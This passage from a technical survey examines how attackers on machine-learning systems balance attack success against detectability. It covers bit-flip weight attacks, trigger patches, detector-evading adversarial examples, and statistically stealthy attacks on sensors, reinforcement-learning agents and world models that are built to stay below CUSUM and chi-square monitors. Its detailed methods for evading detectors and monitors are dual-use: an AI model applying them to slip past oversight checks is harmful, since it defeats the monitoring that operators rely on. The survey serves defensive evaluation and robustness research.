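Fine-tuning retrains the last layer with no limit on the size of the change. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the work, describes it as the same objective without the constraints. Fine-tuning still lost 10 points of accuracy with the same 512 benign samples as TA-LBF. These amount to about one sample for every two labels, too few to determine the layer's half a million weights. But fine-tuning can also change weights that TA-LBF cannot. TA-LBF has only 8,192 bits to choose from, so fine-tuning, which flips 277,424,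 must also have changed the weights of other labels. The table cannot separate the effect of removing the flip limit from the effect of changing other labels' weights.

The gradient descent attack uses no benign samples, but it compresses its changes. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 0.24 points, compared with 0.09 for TA-LBF. Keeping the change small therefore seems to provide most of the protection there, with the benign-behaviour term adding little. The term matters more on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 92.16% to 86.73% under the gradient descent attack and to 88.20% under TA-LBF. The two attacks search in different ways, so these gaps only roughly measure the term's value.

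T-BFA is the hardest to compare, since its goal is to redirect a whole class and not one image.

On ImageNet, TA-LBF causes a net loss of 45 correct answers out of 50,000, which is too small for an ordinary accuracy check to detect. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy by 4 points, which is easy to detect. The difference is probably due to the number of labels. The attack alters the weights for two labels, which cover a fifth of CIFAR-10 but only 0.2% of ImageNet.

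The small number of flips does not hold everywhere either. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, adapted the attacks to the same single-image goal and ran them on other networks. For 8-bit models, the average numbers of flips were:

| Dataset and network | TA-LBF | T-BFA | Fault sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.2 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 32.9 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
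| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 6.9 | 17.4 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 90.9 | 98.0 | 154.8 |

TA-LBF needed the fewest flips on ImageNet but the most on CIFAR-10. It often kept slightly more accuracy than the other two, so some of the extra flips may have helped limit side effects.

### Varying λ, k and the number of samples

The TA-LBF experiments also change one setting at a time, on an 8-bit ResNet for CIFAR-10. With k fixed at 20, every attack succeeded when λ was below 20. Larger values of λ preserved more accuracy but made some attacks fail. With λ fixed at 10, k capped the number of bit flips as intended. Accuracy improved as the number of benign samples rose from 25 to about 200, but hardly changed between 200 and 800. Those 200 samples are fewer than the fault sneaking attack needed on the same dataset, perhaps because TA-LBF can change far fewer weights.

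In the main results, the attacker tunes λ and k separately for each image. The attacker starts with a large λ (10,000 on ImageNet with ResNet-18) and a k of 5, then halves λ until the attack succeeds. If eight values of λ all fail, the attacker doubles k and starts again. The 100% success rate therefore comes from trying up to 32 combinations per image, beginning with the stealthiest. The attack used 7.37 flips on average, so five were often not enough.

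A defender can increase the size term by forcing the attacker to flip more bits. One training method, piece-wise clustering, pushes weights away from zero, and it raised the average number of flips on ImageNet from 7.37 to 51. The attack still succeeded on every image, and the defence lowered the model's accuracy to 63.6% even without an attack. Doubling the network's width raised accuracy to 71.35% but raised the number of flips only to 8.5.

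### Moving the change somewhere else

An attacker who can change both the weights and the input can exchange one kind of change for the other. Bai and colleagues add a trigger, a square patch that the attacker designs together with the flips. On CIFAR-10, with 32 × 32 images and a clean accuracy of 92.16%, the size of the patch determined nearly everything else:

| Patch | Flipped bits | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
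|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 14.9 | 95.0% | 51.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 9.6 | 95.2% | 75.4% |
| 10 × 10 | 4.3 | 95.7% | 88.8% |
| 12 × 12 | 1.5 | 98.6% | 91.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.1 | 99.99% | 92.15% |

The largest patch covers a quarter of the image and usually works without any flips. The attack is then a universal perturbation against an unmodified model, so inspecting the weights would not reveal it, although the patch is easy to see in the image. The smallest patch is less conspicuous, but the model then gets almost half of ordinary images wrong.

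Dong and colleagues' attacker makes part of the change before the model is deployed. The attacker trains the model and releases a version that behaves normally, even on the target image, but differs very little from a malicious version. The objective covers both versions, and its size term is the distance between them. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the malicious version differed from the original model by 48 bits on average but from the released one by only 1.17, so most of the change was in place before deployment. If the user first retrained the released model on a few clean images, the planned bit flips worked in only 21% to 51% of cases, depending on the network.

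### Checks that ignore the balance

A large λ makes an accuracy test easier to pass. According to Bai and colleagues, flipping bits in a running system takes time and causes unusual activity, such as suspicious use of the processor's cache, which a system monitor may detect. A small k helps the attacker avoid this kind of detection because fewer flips cause less unusual activity.

Adjusting λ or k does not help the attacker evade an integrity check on the weights themselves, such as the hash comparison that Tyukin and colleagues propose. The weights fail this check whether the attacker flips one bit or 277,424.

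The check has to cover the copy in memory that the model runs on, because changing bits there doesn't change the file on disk or its hash. Hashing a large model takes time, so a device will probably do it only at intervals, and an attack can stay active until the next check. In Dong and colleagues' attack, the attacker releases the model and so supplies the trusted copy. A hash check would therefore pass the released model, but it would catch the later bit flip.

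Bai and colleagues also mention error-correcting codes, which use extra bits to repair errors in memory. A common type can repair one wrong bit in each 64-bit word and detect two. The weights that TA-LBF may alter in ResNet-18 fill 128 such words. If it flipped seven of their bits at random, there would be about an 85% chance that all seven were in different words and could be repaired. Flipping fewer bits helps against a system monitor but makes a full repair more likely.

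A server in federated learning can't check updates against a hash, because nobody knows in advance what an honest participant's update should be. The server has to judge updates by their accuracy, distance or direction, and an attacker can add a term to the objective for each of these.

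## How the terms are weighed against each other

The terms of an attack objective compete, and usually no attack is best on all of them. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto front. Moving along the front improves some terms and worsens others. The trade-off weights, or whatever the attacker uses instead, determine where on the front the search ends.

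### What a weighted sum can miss

Take three attacks, each with a score for goal loss and one for detectability, where lower is better:

| Attack | Goal loss | Detectability | Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose candidate A has a goal loss of 0 and a detectability of 1, B has a goal loss of 1 and a detectability of 0, and C has 0.6 for both. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of w on goal loss and 1 − w on detectability, the weighted sums are 1 − w for A, w for B and 0.6 for C. Either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so A or B always has a lower sum than C, and no weights select C. Minimising goal loss with detectability limited to 0.7 does select C, because the limit rules out A, and C has a lower goal loss than B.

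On a graph, C lies on the far side of the straight line between A and B. If it had scored 0.4 on both aims, it would lie on the near side, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. When every point on a front between its two endpoints lies on the far side of the line joining them, a weighted sum finds only the endpoints. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey of methods for balancing several losses.

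Minimising a weighted sum of goal loss and detectability may exclude the only useful attack. Suppose goal loss is the chance that an attack fails, and detectability is the chance that a detector flags it. Attack A always works but is always flagged, attack B is never flagged but never works, and attack C has a 60% chance of failing and a 60% chance of being flagged. If failure and detection are independent, C works without being flagged in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of attempts, while A and B never do. Yet no choice of weights gives C the lowest sum, because a sum lets success on one aim make up for complete failure on the other, while the attacker needs both at once.

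Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the continuous example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. The Pareto front is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising cos x + c × sin x gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which keeps sin x lower than necessary. With a limit of 0.5, the correct answer is x = 0.52, which no value of c gives.

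Chen and colleagues also describe a formula that minimises only the largest of the weighted terms. With equal weights, A and B score 0.5 and C scores 0.3, so C is the best of the three. This formula can reach every part of the Pareto front, but its gradient changes abruptly whenever a different term becomes the largest, which slows gradient descent.

### Five ways to set the balance

| Method | What the attacker chooses | What the search updates | How it can fail |
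|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | A number for each term | The attack | Misses part of the front, or the numbers are wrong |
| Budget | A limit on a quantity | The attack, kept within the limit | Many limits are hard to enforce |
| Alternating steps | The number of steps for each term | The attack, for one term at a time | Each step undoes the last |
| Adaptive weights | A limit, and a step size for the weights | The attack and the weights | The weights oscillate or adapt too slowly |
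| Priority rule | The order of the aims, and a tolerance | The attack, mainly for the first aim | The other aims gain little |

A fixed weight does not specify a particular result, so attackers have to search for a suitable value, as Carlini and Wagner did for c. Such a search can easily miss, as Ramirez and colleagues found when they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. An adaptive weight came that close for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid, and the classifier was then 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid would probably contain a fixed weight that works. Extra runs take little compute when attacking one image, but much more when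 each run requires training a poisoned model.

Attackers can enforce an L∞ budget by clipping the perturbation, but they can't enforce a limit on a detector's score as simply, because the nearest image with an acceptable score is hard to compute. They therefore usually include the detector's score in the objective.

Alternating between terms is similar to using a weighted sum, because two small steps, one for each term, end up almost where one step on their sum would. The number of steps on each term acts as its weight, so taking ten stealth steps for every goal step, as in the federated attack on the sandal, resembles giving the stealth term a weight of ten. Alternation differs more from a sum when every step has the same length, because a larger gradient then doesn't give a term more influence.

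Adaptive weights grow while the attack breaks a limit and shrink when it has room to spare. The linear classifier from earlier shows the mechanism. The correct label leads by 2 − 4t after a change of size t, and the attacker wants the smallest t that removes the lead. The weight λ starts at zero. In each round, the attacker

- finds the t that minimises t² + λ × (2 − 4t), which is 2λ;
- adds η times the remaining lead to λ, but never lets λ fall below zero.

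| Round | t with η = 0.1 | t with η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 1.20 |

With η = 0.1, the search approaches the correct answer, 0.5, and λ approaches 0.25, the smallest weight that worked in the earlier example. With η = 0.3, the search alternates forever between no change and a change more than twice as large as necessary. With η = 0.001, it takes more than 500 rounds to get within 1% of the answer.

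These methods are called primal-dual, with the attack as the primal variable and the weights as the dual variables. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applied one version to adversarial examples. This version runs an approximate search, uses the result to update the weights, and searches again. On the quarter circle, Ramirez and colleagues found that the simplest primal-dual updates never settle. With enough damping, the method found the correct answer at every limit they tested, but the damping is another setting to tune.

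A strict priority rule uses detectability only to break ties on the goal, so it selects A, even though the detector always flags it. Adding a tolerance sets a budget for goal loss, such as 0.65, and the attacker picks the least detectable attack within that budget, which is C.

### Terms that differ in scale, speed or direction

If a goal loss of about 2 is added to a detector score of about 200, a 2% fall in the score lowers the total twice as much as eliminating the goal loss. Taking the logarithm of each term makes equal percentage changes count equally. Another remedy is to rescale the terms so that their gradients have similar lengths. According to Chen and colleagues, such methods find a single point on the Pareto front and give no control over which one. Methods that need a separate gradient for each term also take more computation.

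Terms of similar size can still improve at different speeds. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, designed a patch for a T-shirt that stops a person detector from finding the wearer. They minimised

1 × detection loss + 4 × similarity loss + 0.5 × smoothness loss

where the similarity loss falls as the patch comes to resemble a chosen harmless picture. It converged much faster than the detection loss, and the total stopped improving. To slow it down, they squared the similarity.

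Their formula does not clearly do this. Squaring the similarity s changes the slope from 1 to 2s, which is smaller only when s is below 0.5. They use cosine similarity, which tends to be high for any two images because pixel values are never negative. For example, random noise with uniformly distributed brightness has a similarity of about 0.87 to a plain grey image. At that level, squaring makes the slope steeper.

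The terms' gradients can also oppose each other. If the goal term's gradient is (1, 0) and the stealth term's is (−0.8, 0.6), their sum is (0.2, 0.6). A small step against this sum lowers the goal loss only a fifth as much as a step against the goal gradient alone with the same step size. If the stealth gradient is twice as long, the sum becomes (−0.6, 1.2), and a small step against it raises the goal loss.

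Training one model on several tasks raises the same problem. Of the methods in the survey, PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient, and CAGrad looks near the average gradient for the direction that maximizes the smallest improvement across the tasks. Both treat the tasks as equally important.

### Primal-dual regularisation at matched success rates

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker designs a change on one model and uses it against others. Under an L∞ budget, these attacks push many pixels all the way to the limit, which causes visible speckles. Dai and colleagues kept the budget and added a penalty on the same norm:

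−classification loss + λ × largest single change

The dual variable is an array with one entry per pixel value. It builds up where the change is large, and each step subtracts it from the direction that the original attack would take. The total strength λ stays fixed, and only the spread of the penalty over the image adapts. The updates can become unstable if the step sizes for the image and the array are too large together.

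They added this method, called ST, to seven existing attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet images. They averaged the success rate over seven target models and the model used to design the attack. At a budget of 16/255, ST improved LPIPS by an average of 17% and NIQE, which rates how natural an image looks without comparing it with the original, by 14%. Success rates changed by less than two percentage points. The largest change to any pixel was usually still 16/255, so the gain probably came from fewer pixels reaching that limit.

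Comparing attacks at a single perturbation budget can mislead when they differ in strength. At 16/255, PGD has a better (lower) LPIPS than OPS, 0.155 against 0.293, but PGD succeeds 32% of the time and OPS 96%. A stronger attack can match a weaker one's success rate with a smaller budget. To succeed about 50% of the time, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255, while MDCSMEF needed only 6/255.

Dai and colleagues therefore varied the budget and compared attacks at equal success rates. These are their results at about 63%, with a different model used to design the attacks. Lower is better on both measures, and the first three attacks are earlier methods designed for stealth:

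| Attack | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with ST | 0.042 | 4.83 |

Most of OPS's advantage probably comes from its own strength. At a fixed budget on this model, adding ST improved LPIPS by only 7% on average over the three attacks tested, far less than the gap between OPS and CAME.

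ST also needs a hand-tuned weight. Dai and colleagues chose λ separately for each attack, with values from 0.25 to 3.9 after rescaling for image size. They tuned it on the same 1,000 images that they used for the results, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new images. They also did not test with human viewers, which they name as a limitation.

### A priority rule for models that adapt at test time

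Some models use test-time adaptation, which means they keep adjusting to the unlabelled inputs they receive, for example to handle fog or camera noise that was absent from their training data. The model normalises its internal values with the mean and spread of each batch, so one user's inputs can affect the answers another user gets.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, create a temporary backdoor. The attacker alters only their own inputs, within an L∞ budget of 16/255, so that the model gives a chosen label to other people's inputs that carry a trigger. The goal term is the cross-entropy on that label. The benign-behaviour term measures how far the attack shifts the model's outputs on ordinary inputs. The gradients of these two terms opposed each other in 99.9% of steps.

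Nguyen and Nguyen argue that the goal should take priority because a failed attack is worthless, however stealthy it is. Their update must stay within a set distance of the goal gradient, which was half the gradient's length in the experiments. Any update that close lowers the goal loss if the step is small enough. The more the goal and stealth gradients conflict, the less the update can move towards the stealth gradient. Within these limits, the rule chooses the direction that most helps whichever term would improve less. Clipping the result to the perturbation budget weakens the guarantee, and about 3% of steps failed to lower the goal loss.

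They compared ways of combining the terms on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. The results are averages over five adaptation methods. The entropy shift measures changes in how uncertain the model is, and inconsistency measures changes in how often its answer differs between an input and an augmented version of it:

| Method | Success rate | Entropy shift | Inconsistency |
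|---|---|---|---|
| Goal term only | 87.4% | 0.245 | 20.1 |
| Plain sum | 37.7% | 0.078 | 5.8 |
| PCGrad | 38.6% | 0.153 | 10.2 |
| CAGrad | 48.7% | 0.165 | 11.0 |
| Priority, same limit in every direction | 79.9% | 0.218 | 16.6 |
| Full priority rule | 91.0% | 0.225 | 20.2 |

The full rule gave the highest success rate, but on these two measures it was barely stealthier than an attack with no stealth term. It had a clearer advantage in keeping the model's label frequencies close to normal, which an operator can monitor without knowing the correct answers. These frequencies diverged from normal by 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for an earlier attack on whole classes. Attacks with only the goal term also caused conspicuous spikes in some labels.

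The plain sum was by far the stealthiest on both measures, but the table has only one set of weights for it. A smaller weight on stealth would probably have given a higher success rate, so the table does not show how much of the gap a better-tuned sum could close. The attacker supplied half of every batch. When that share varied and was mostly near 10%, the average success rate fell to about 38%.

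### When a poor balance flatters a defence

A tester who tried only the plain sum would have measured a 38% success rate against models on which 91% was possible. The same mistake makes defences look stronger than they are. Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found a similar imbalance even within the margin loss, which is the difference between two scores. If one score has a much larger gradient than the other, it can steer the search in a poor direction. Six of the 17 defences they examined had this problem, and an attack that used the two scores separately lowered their measured robustness by a further 2%.

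Defences that include a detector are harder to test because the attack must fool both the classifier and the detector. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) describe a common failure called perturbation waste, in which an attack satisfies one requirement by more than it needs to while still failing the other. For example, if a detector raises an alarm above a score of 0.5, an attack that lowers the score to 0.01 while the classifier still predicts the correct label has used part of its perturbation budget on unnecessary stealth. A tester who sees only that the attack failed may attribute the failure to the defence rather than to the attack's poor balance.

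A weighted sum can waste effort this way because lowering the detector score still improves the sum after the score has passed the threshold. Bryniarski and colleagues add that the weight has to work at both the start and the end of the search, and that sometimes no single value does. Once they corrected for the waste, four published detectors failed.

Tests with a single setting remain in use. *USAD* (2026), which compares a group of inputs statistically with clean data, tests its detector against an attacker who maximises

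classification loss − detection statistic

The formula has no explicit weight, which is equivalent to a weight of 1. The effect of that weight on stealth depends on the scale of the statistic, so the test covers one arbitrary point on the trade-off front. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the changes stay within their limits, and reporting the attack's success, so that a weak attack is not mistaken for a strong detector.

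### Reporting the whole curve

Consider an invented test on 100 images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. The tester sets the detector's false positive rate to 5% and tries three weights on stealth:

| Weight on stealth | Misclassified | Misclassified and undetected | Evasion rate among the misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Medium | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| High | 20 | 19 | 95% |

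The low weight gives the highest misclassification rate and the high weight gives the highest evasion rate, but the medium weight gets the most attacks past the whole system, which only the third column measures. A tester who tried only the low weight would report that the system handled 95% of attacked images safely, but with the medium weight it handles only 68% safely.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports this joint success rate for its detector at three weights from 0.25 to 1. At a false positive rate of 5%, one component of the detector kept the system safe on only 21% to 23% of images, and adding another component raised that share to about 93%. The results hardly changed across the three weights, but these span only a factor of four, far less than the range Carlini and Wagner tried for c.

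The false positive rate needs the same care as the weight, because a stricter limit on false alarms lets more attacks through. Bryniarski and colleagues report attack success at false positive rates of 5% and 50%, along with the full curve of detection rate against false positive rate. The 50% setting is extreme, since it would reject half of all normal inputs. Dai and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of perturbation budgets instead of at a single one. The equivalent for a detector is to plot joint success against budget, using the most effective weight at each point and stating the false positive rate.

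Even such a curve can understate the risk if it uses one weight for all images, because an attack that fails on an image at one weight may succeed at another. The bit-flip attack on single images tuned its weight separately for each image. In the invented test, the attack succeeds on 32 of the 100 images at the best single weight, but an attacker who tries all three weights on each image could succeed on as many as 56.

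## How small deviations add up when a detector watches over time

A vehicle reads its sensors many times a second, and an attack on it may last for minutes. A deviation too small to stand out in one reading can become obvious in the average of thousands. The attacker's stealth term therefore has to cover the whole sequence of readings, because a limit on each reading alone still lets the total deviation grow.

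### Two measures of detectability

Suppose a detector receives data from one of two sources, normal or attacked. If both sources produce every outcome with the same probability, no detector can do better than chance. The more the two probability distributions differ, the better the best possible detector performs.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. The outcomes that set off a detector's alarm are one such set, so the distance is the largest gap any detector can achieve between its detection rate and its false positive rate. At a distance of 0.3, a detector with a 5% false positive rate can flag at most 35% of attacks.

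Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log-likelihood ratio:

KL(P, Q) = average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For independent observations, the KL divergence of a sequence is the sum of the divergences of its parts, so an attacker can include it in an objective as a sum of per-step terms. Total variation distance is never more than √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

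Take a sensor whose readings follow a normal distribution, and an attacker who shifts every reading by δ standard deviations. After n independent readings,

KL = nδ²/2

total variation = 2Φ(δ√n/2) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For a shift of 0.1, this gives:

| Readings | KL divergence | Best detector's gap | Shift that would keep the gap at 0.04 |
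|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.003 |

To stay equally hard to detect, the attacker has to shrink the shift in each reading in proportion to one over the square root of the number of readings. The total shift still grows, from 0.1 after one reading to 1 after 100 and about 3.2 after 1,000, so a patient attacker can still gain if the harm accumulates.

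### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the readings are independent, that the defender knows the innocent distribution exactly, and that the defender knows what kind of shift to look for. Relaxing one assumption at a time changes the best gap after 1,000 readings considerably:

| Situation | Gap |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.89 |
| Each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before | 0.29 |
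| The defender estimates the normal mean from 1,000 clean readings | 0.74 |
| A shift of the same overall size could lie in any direction across 100 sensors | 0.26 |

A drifting baseline makes detection even harder. If wear or weather can move the normal mean by 0.1 standard deviations, a detector can use more readings to confirm that the mean has moved, but not to tell whether an attack moved it.

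### Adding up the evidence

A check that looks at one reading at a time and raises an alarm beyond 2.58 standard deviations has a false positive rate of 1%. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises the alarm rate only to 1.04%. Over 1,000 readings, that means an average of 10.4 alarms instead of 10, a difference too small to notice, although the best detector has a gap of 0.89 on the same data.

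A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, keeps a running score instead. After each reading, it adds the log-likelihood ratio of "attacked" to "innocent", resets the score to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In the sensor example, a reading x adds 0.1x − 0.005, which averages −0.005 without an attack and +0.005 with one. The reset prevents a long innocent period from building up a large negative score that would delay a later alarm.

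Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, base their stealth term on the theory of such detectors. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable detection delay is roughly

log(average time between false alarms) / KL divergence per observation

and CUSUM achieves it. If the defender accepts one false alarm per million readings, a shift of 0.1 takes about 2,800 readings to detect and a shift of 1 takes about 28.

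Russo and Proutiere study an attacker who alters the actions a controller sends to a system. They argue that limiting the size of each alteration does not guarantee stealth, because it doesn't account for how the system normally moves between states. They limit the KL divergence per step instead. In a simulated stock-keeping problem, their attack took about three times as long to detect as a size-limited attack that did similar damage.

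They also find that random attacks on linear systems generally beat deterministic ones. The sensor example suggests why. If the attacker shifts each reading by 0.1 up or down at random, the mean stays the same and the KL divergence per reading falls from 0.005 to about 0.000025. The detector then needs about 200 times as many readings. Random shifts help only an attacker who benefits from errors in both directions.

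Switching the attack on and off is less useful if the attacker needs a certain total shift. Shifting 10 readings out of 100 by a full standard deviation gives the same total as shifting all 100 by 0.1, but the KL divergence is 5 instead of 0.5 if the detector knows which readings to check. Even if the detector doesn't know, no pattern with the same average total has a lower divergence than shifting all the readings equally. Delaying the attack doesn't help in the long run either. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its detection statistic has the same long-run limits for any finite delay.

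### Illusory attacks

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, called the return. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, consider an attacker who falsifies what such an agent observes. The attacker solves

minimise the agent's expected return, with KL(normal sequence, attacked sequence) ≤ ε

where a sequence contains all the observations and actions of one run, or episode. With ε = 0.01, for example, a detector with a 3% false positive rate can flag at most about 6% of attacked episodes. The divergence also adds up over independent episodes, so an agent that faces the same attack 100 times has far more evidence than one that faces it once. Only an attack with a divergence of exactly zero, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call a perfect illusory attack, stays undetectable for ever.

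Their smallest example has two starting states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The agent observes the state and picks one of two actions, and its expected return is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state lowers the return to 0, but the agent then observes the rarer state two-thirds of the time. The perfect attack always lies about the rarer state and lies about the more common one half the time. The reported frequencies then match the true probabilities, and the return is 1/6, so the attacker gives up a sixth of the possible damage to stay perfectly hidden.

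In longer tasks, the attacker can pick a false starting state and feed the agent observations from a simulation of the normal environment, which responds to the agent's actions as the real one would. Each observation follows plausibly from the last, although none shows the real system's state. The false observations can be far from the true ones, so a term penalizing perturbation size would rule out attacks that this detector cannot catch.

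Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attacks with a small non-zero ε, using an adaptive trade-off weight, and tested them on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The agent's detector was trained on normal episodes and used a CUSUM rule set to a 3% false positive rate. It flagged earlier attacks nearly every time but seldom flagged the illusory ones. The earlier attacks did more damage without a detector, but almost none once flagged episodes counted as failed attacks.

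These results partly reflect tuning, since Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task. A more sensitive detector might catch the same attacks. The attacker also needed to know how the normal environment behaves. In a study with ten people, the rates at which they called illusory and clean videos suspicious did not differ significantly, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

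An attack can change smoothly over time and still not match the normal sequence. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack agents that act on video, with a budget of 24/255 per frame and a moving average that keeps the perturbation from flickering. In a simulated walking task, the attack lowered the return by 26%. An earlier attack that adds one fixed pattern to every frame lowered it by 23% and scored zero, the best possible, on the paper's measure of variation over time. Less flicker may help against a human viewer, but a defender who knows what the average frame should look like can reveal a fixed pattern by averaging many frames.

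### A vehicle that leaves its lane

Many control systems predict each sensor reading from earlier ones and check the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction. The usual chi-square check squares the residuals, scales them by their normal variance and raises an alarm when the sum is too large. An attacker who keeps every residual small passes this check, but the errors the attacker introduces can still accumulate in the system.

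A recent example comes from ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their attacker learns from recordings of normal driving and falsifies the sensor for a vehicle's sideways position. The attack objective is

distribution-matching term + λ × residual penalty − impact term

The impact term is the squared distance between the false and true readings. The residual penalty applies only when the attacker's own estimate of the residual exceeds the 99th percentile for normal driving. The distribution-matching term uses a second network to measure how much stretches of attacked data differ from normal ones, including in how the falsified sensor relates to the others.

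They tested the terms on a simulated lane change, with these results:

| Terms in the objective | Peak deviation | Chi-square alarm rate | Average chi-square score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.9% | 3.01 |
| Impact only | 500 | 75.5% | 32,000 |
| Residual penalty only | 0.16 | 0.5% | 2.09 |
| Impact and residual penalty | 2.07 | 0.4% | 2.09 |
| All three | 2.51 | 0.7% | 2.21 |

With all three terms, the vehicle strayed up to 2.51 m and spent 3.4 seconds outside its lane. The residual penalty provides nearly all the stealth in this table. Adding the distribution-matching term raised the damage and slightly raised the alarm rate, so any stealth benefit from that term would have to appear in other checks.

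The alarm rate looked normal during the attack, but the average score fell from 3.01 to 2.21, probably because the attack replaces a noisy reading with a smoother, predicted one. Each of the three sensors normally adds about 1 to the score, so losing most of one sensor's noise would explain the drop. The simulation takes 1,000 readings a second, so if the scores were independent, their one-second average would have a standard error of about 0.08, a tenth of the drop. A detector that also checked for unusually small residuals might therefore have caught the attack quickly.

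At a false positive rate of 1%, two learned intrusion detectors that watch only the falsified sensor flagged 0.1% of the attack samples, a smaller share than they would flag in clean data. Three that compare several sensors flagged 23% to 28%. Even the two detectors trained on labelled examples of this attack missed about three-quarters of the samples, as ud din and colleagues stress. But a detection rate of 25% per sample is high for a system that watches over time, because it means about 25 alarms in 100 independent samples, compared with about one in clean data.

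In a second test, on a real-time truck simulator, the attack changed the vehicle's speed by up to 7.7 km/h. The residual exceeded its threshold in 0.43% of readings, consistent with normal driving.

The mathematics behind the attack concerns quantities that a vehicle accumulates, such as position. A constant bias in the residual can make the error in such a quantity grow in proportion to time, while the average shift in the chi-square score stays the same at every step. ud din and colleagues conclude that damage relative to detectability has no upper limit, but this compares accumulated damage with detectability at a single step. Over the whole sequence, the KL divergence also grows in proportion to time. An attacker who keeps the total divergence fixed has to use a smaller bias in a longer attack, so an attack that lasts 100 times as long does only ten times the damage. The ratio of damage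 to detectability still has no upper limit, but it grows much more slowly.

### One instant or the whole path

Control engineers measure stealth either at a single instant or over a long horizon. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, take the defender's side and use the divergence at a single instant. For a constant bias on one sensor, this divergence equals the squared shift in the residual divided by twice the residual's variance. They note that a measure over a long horizon is awkward for designing a detector because it needs long observation periods and large statistical models.

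They first find the bias that does a required amount of damage with the smallest divergence, then tune the system's predictor to make that divergence as large as possible. Timing matters because the predictor reacts to the false readings and may absorb part of the bias. When the attack starts, the best predictor is the Kalman filter, a standard predictor for noisy linear systems, whichever sensors the attacker controls. One step later, or after the system has settled, a different predictor may be better.

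*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) models an attacker who weighs the damage to a controller's performance against the log-likelihood ratio of its entire history of prediction errors. Like CUSUM, this ratio adds up a consistent bias in the errors over time, whereas a chi-square score depends on how large the errors are but not on whether they consistently fall in the same direction. In simulations, the resulting attacks balanced damage and stealth better than simpler designs did.

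### Poisoned world models

Some agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attack such a model through the data used to update it. The attacker looks for a harmful world model close to the clean one, then alters up to 10% of 5,000 recorded transitions so that training moves towards it. The alterations minimise

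(1 − α) × mismatch with the desired training direction + α × sum of (size of change − normal prediction error)²

The second term makes each change about as large as the clean model's usual error, rather than pushing it to zero, so that an altered record looks like an ordinary misprediction.

In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, a CUSUM detector had an AUC of 0.864 when α was 0.1, and flagged 40% of the poisoned sequences at a false positive rate of 6%. At the main setting of 0.9 its AUC was 0.509, barely better than guessing, and it flagged 8%. The damage at that setting varied by task:

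| Task | Return | Return after random changes | Prediction error on the training data | Prediction error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
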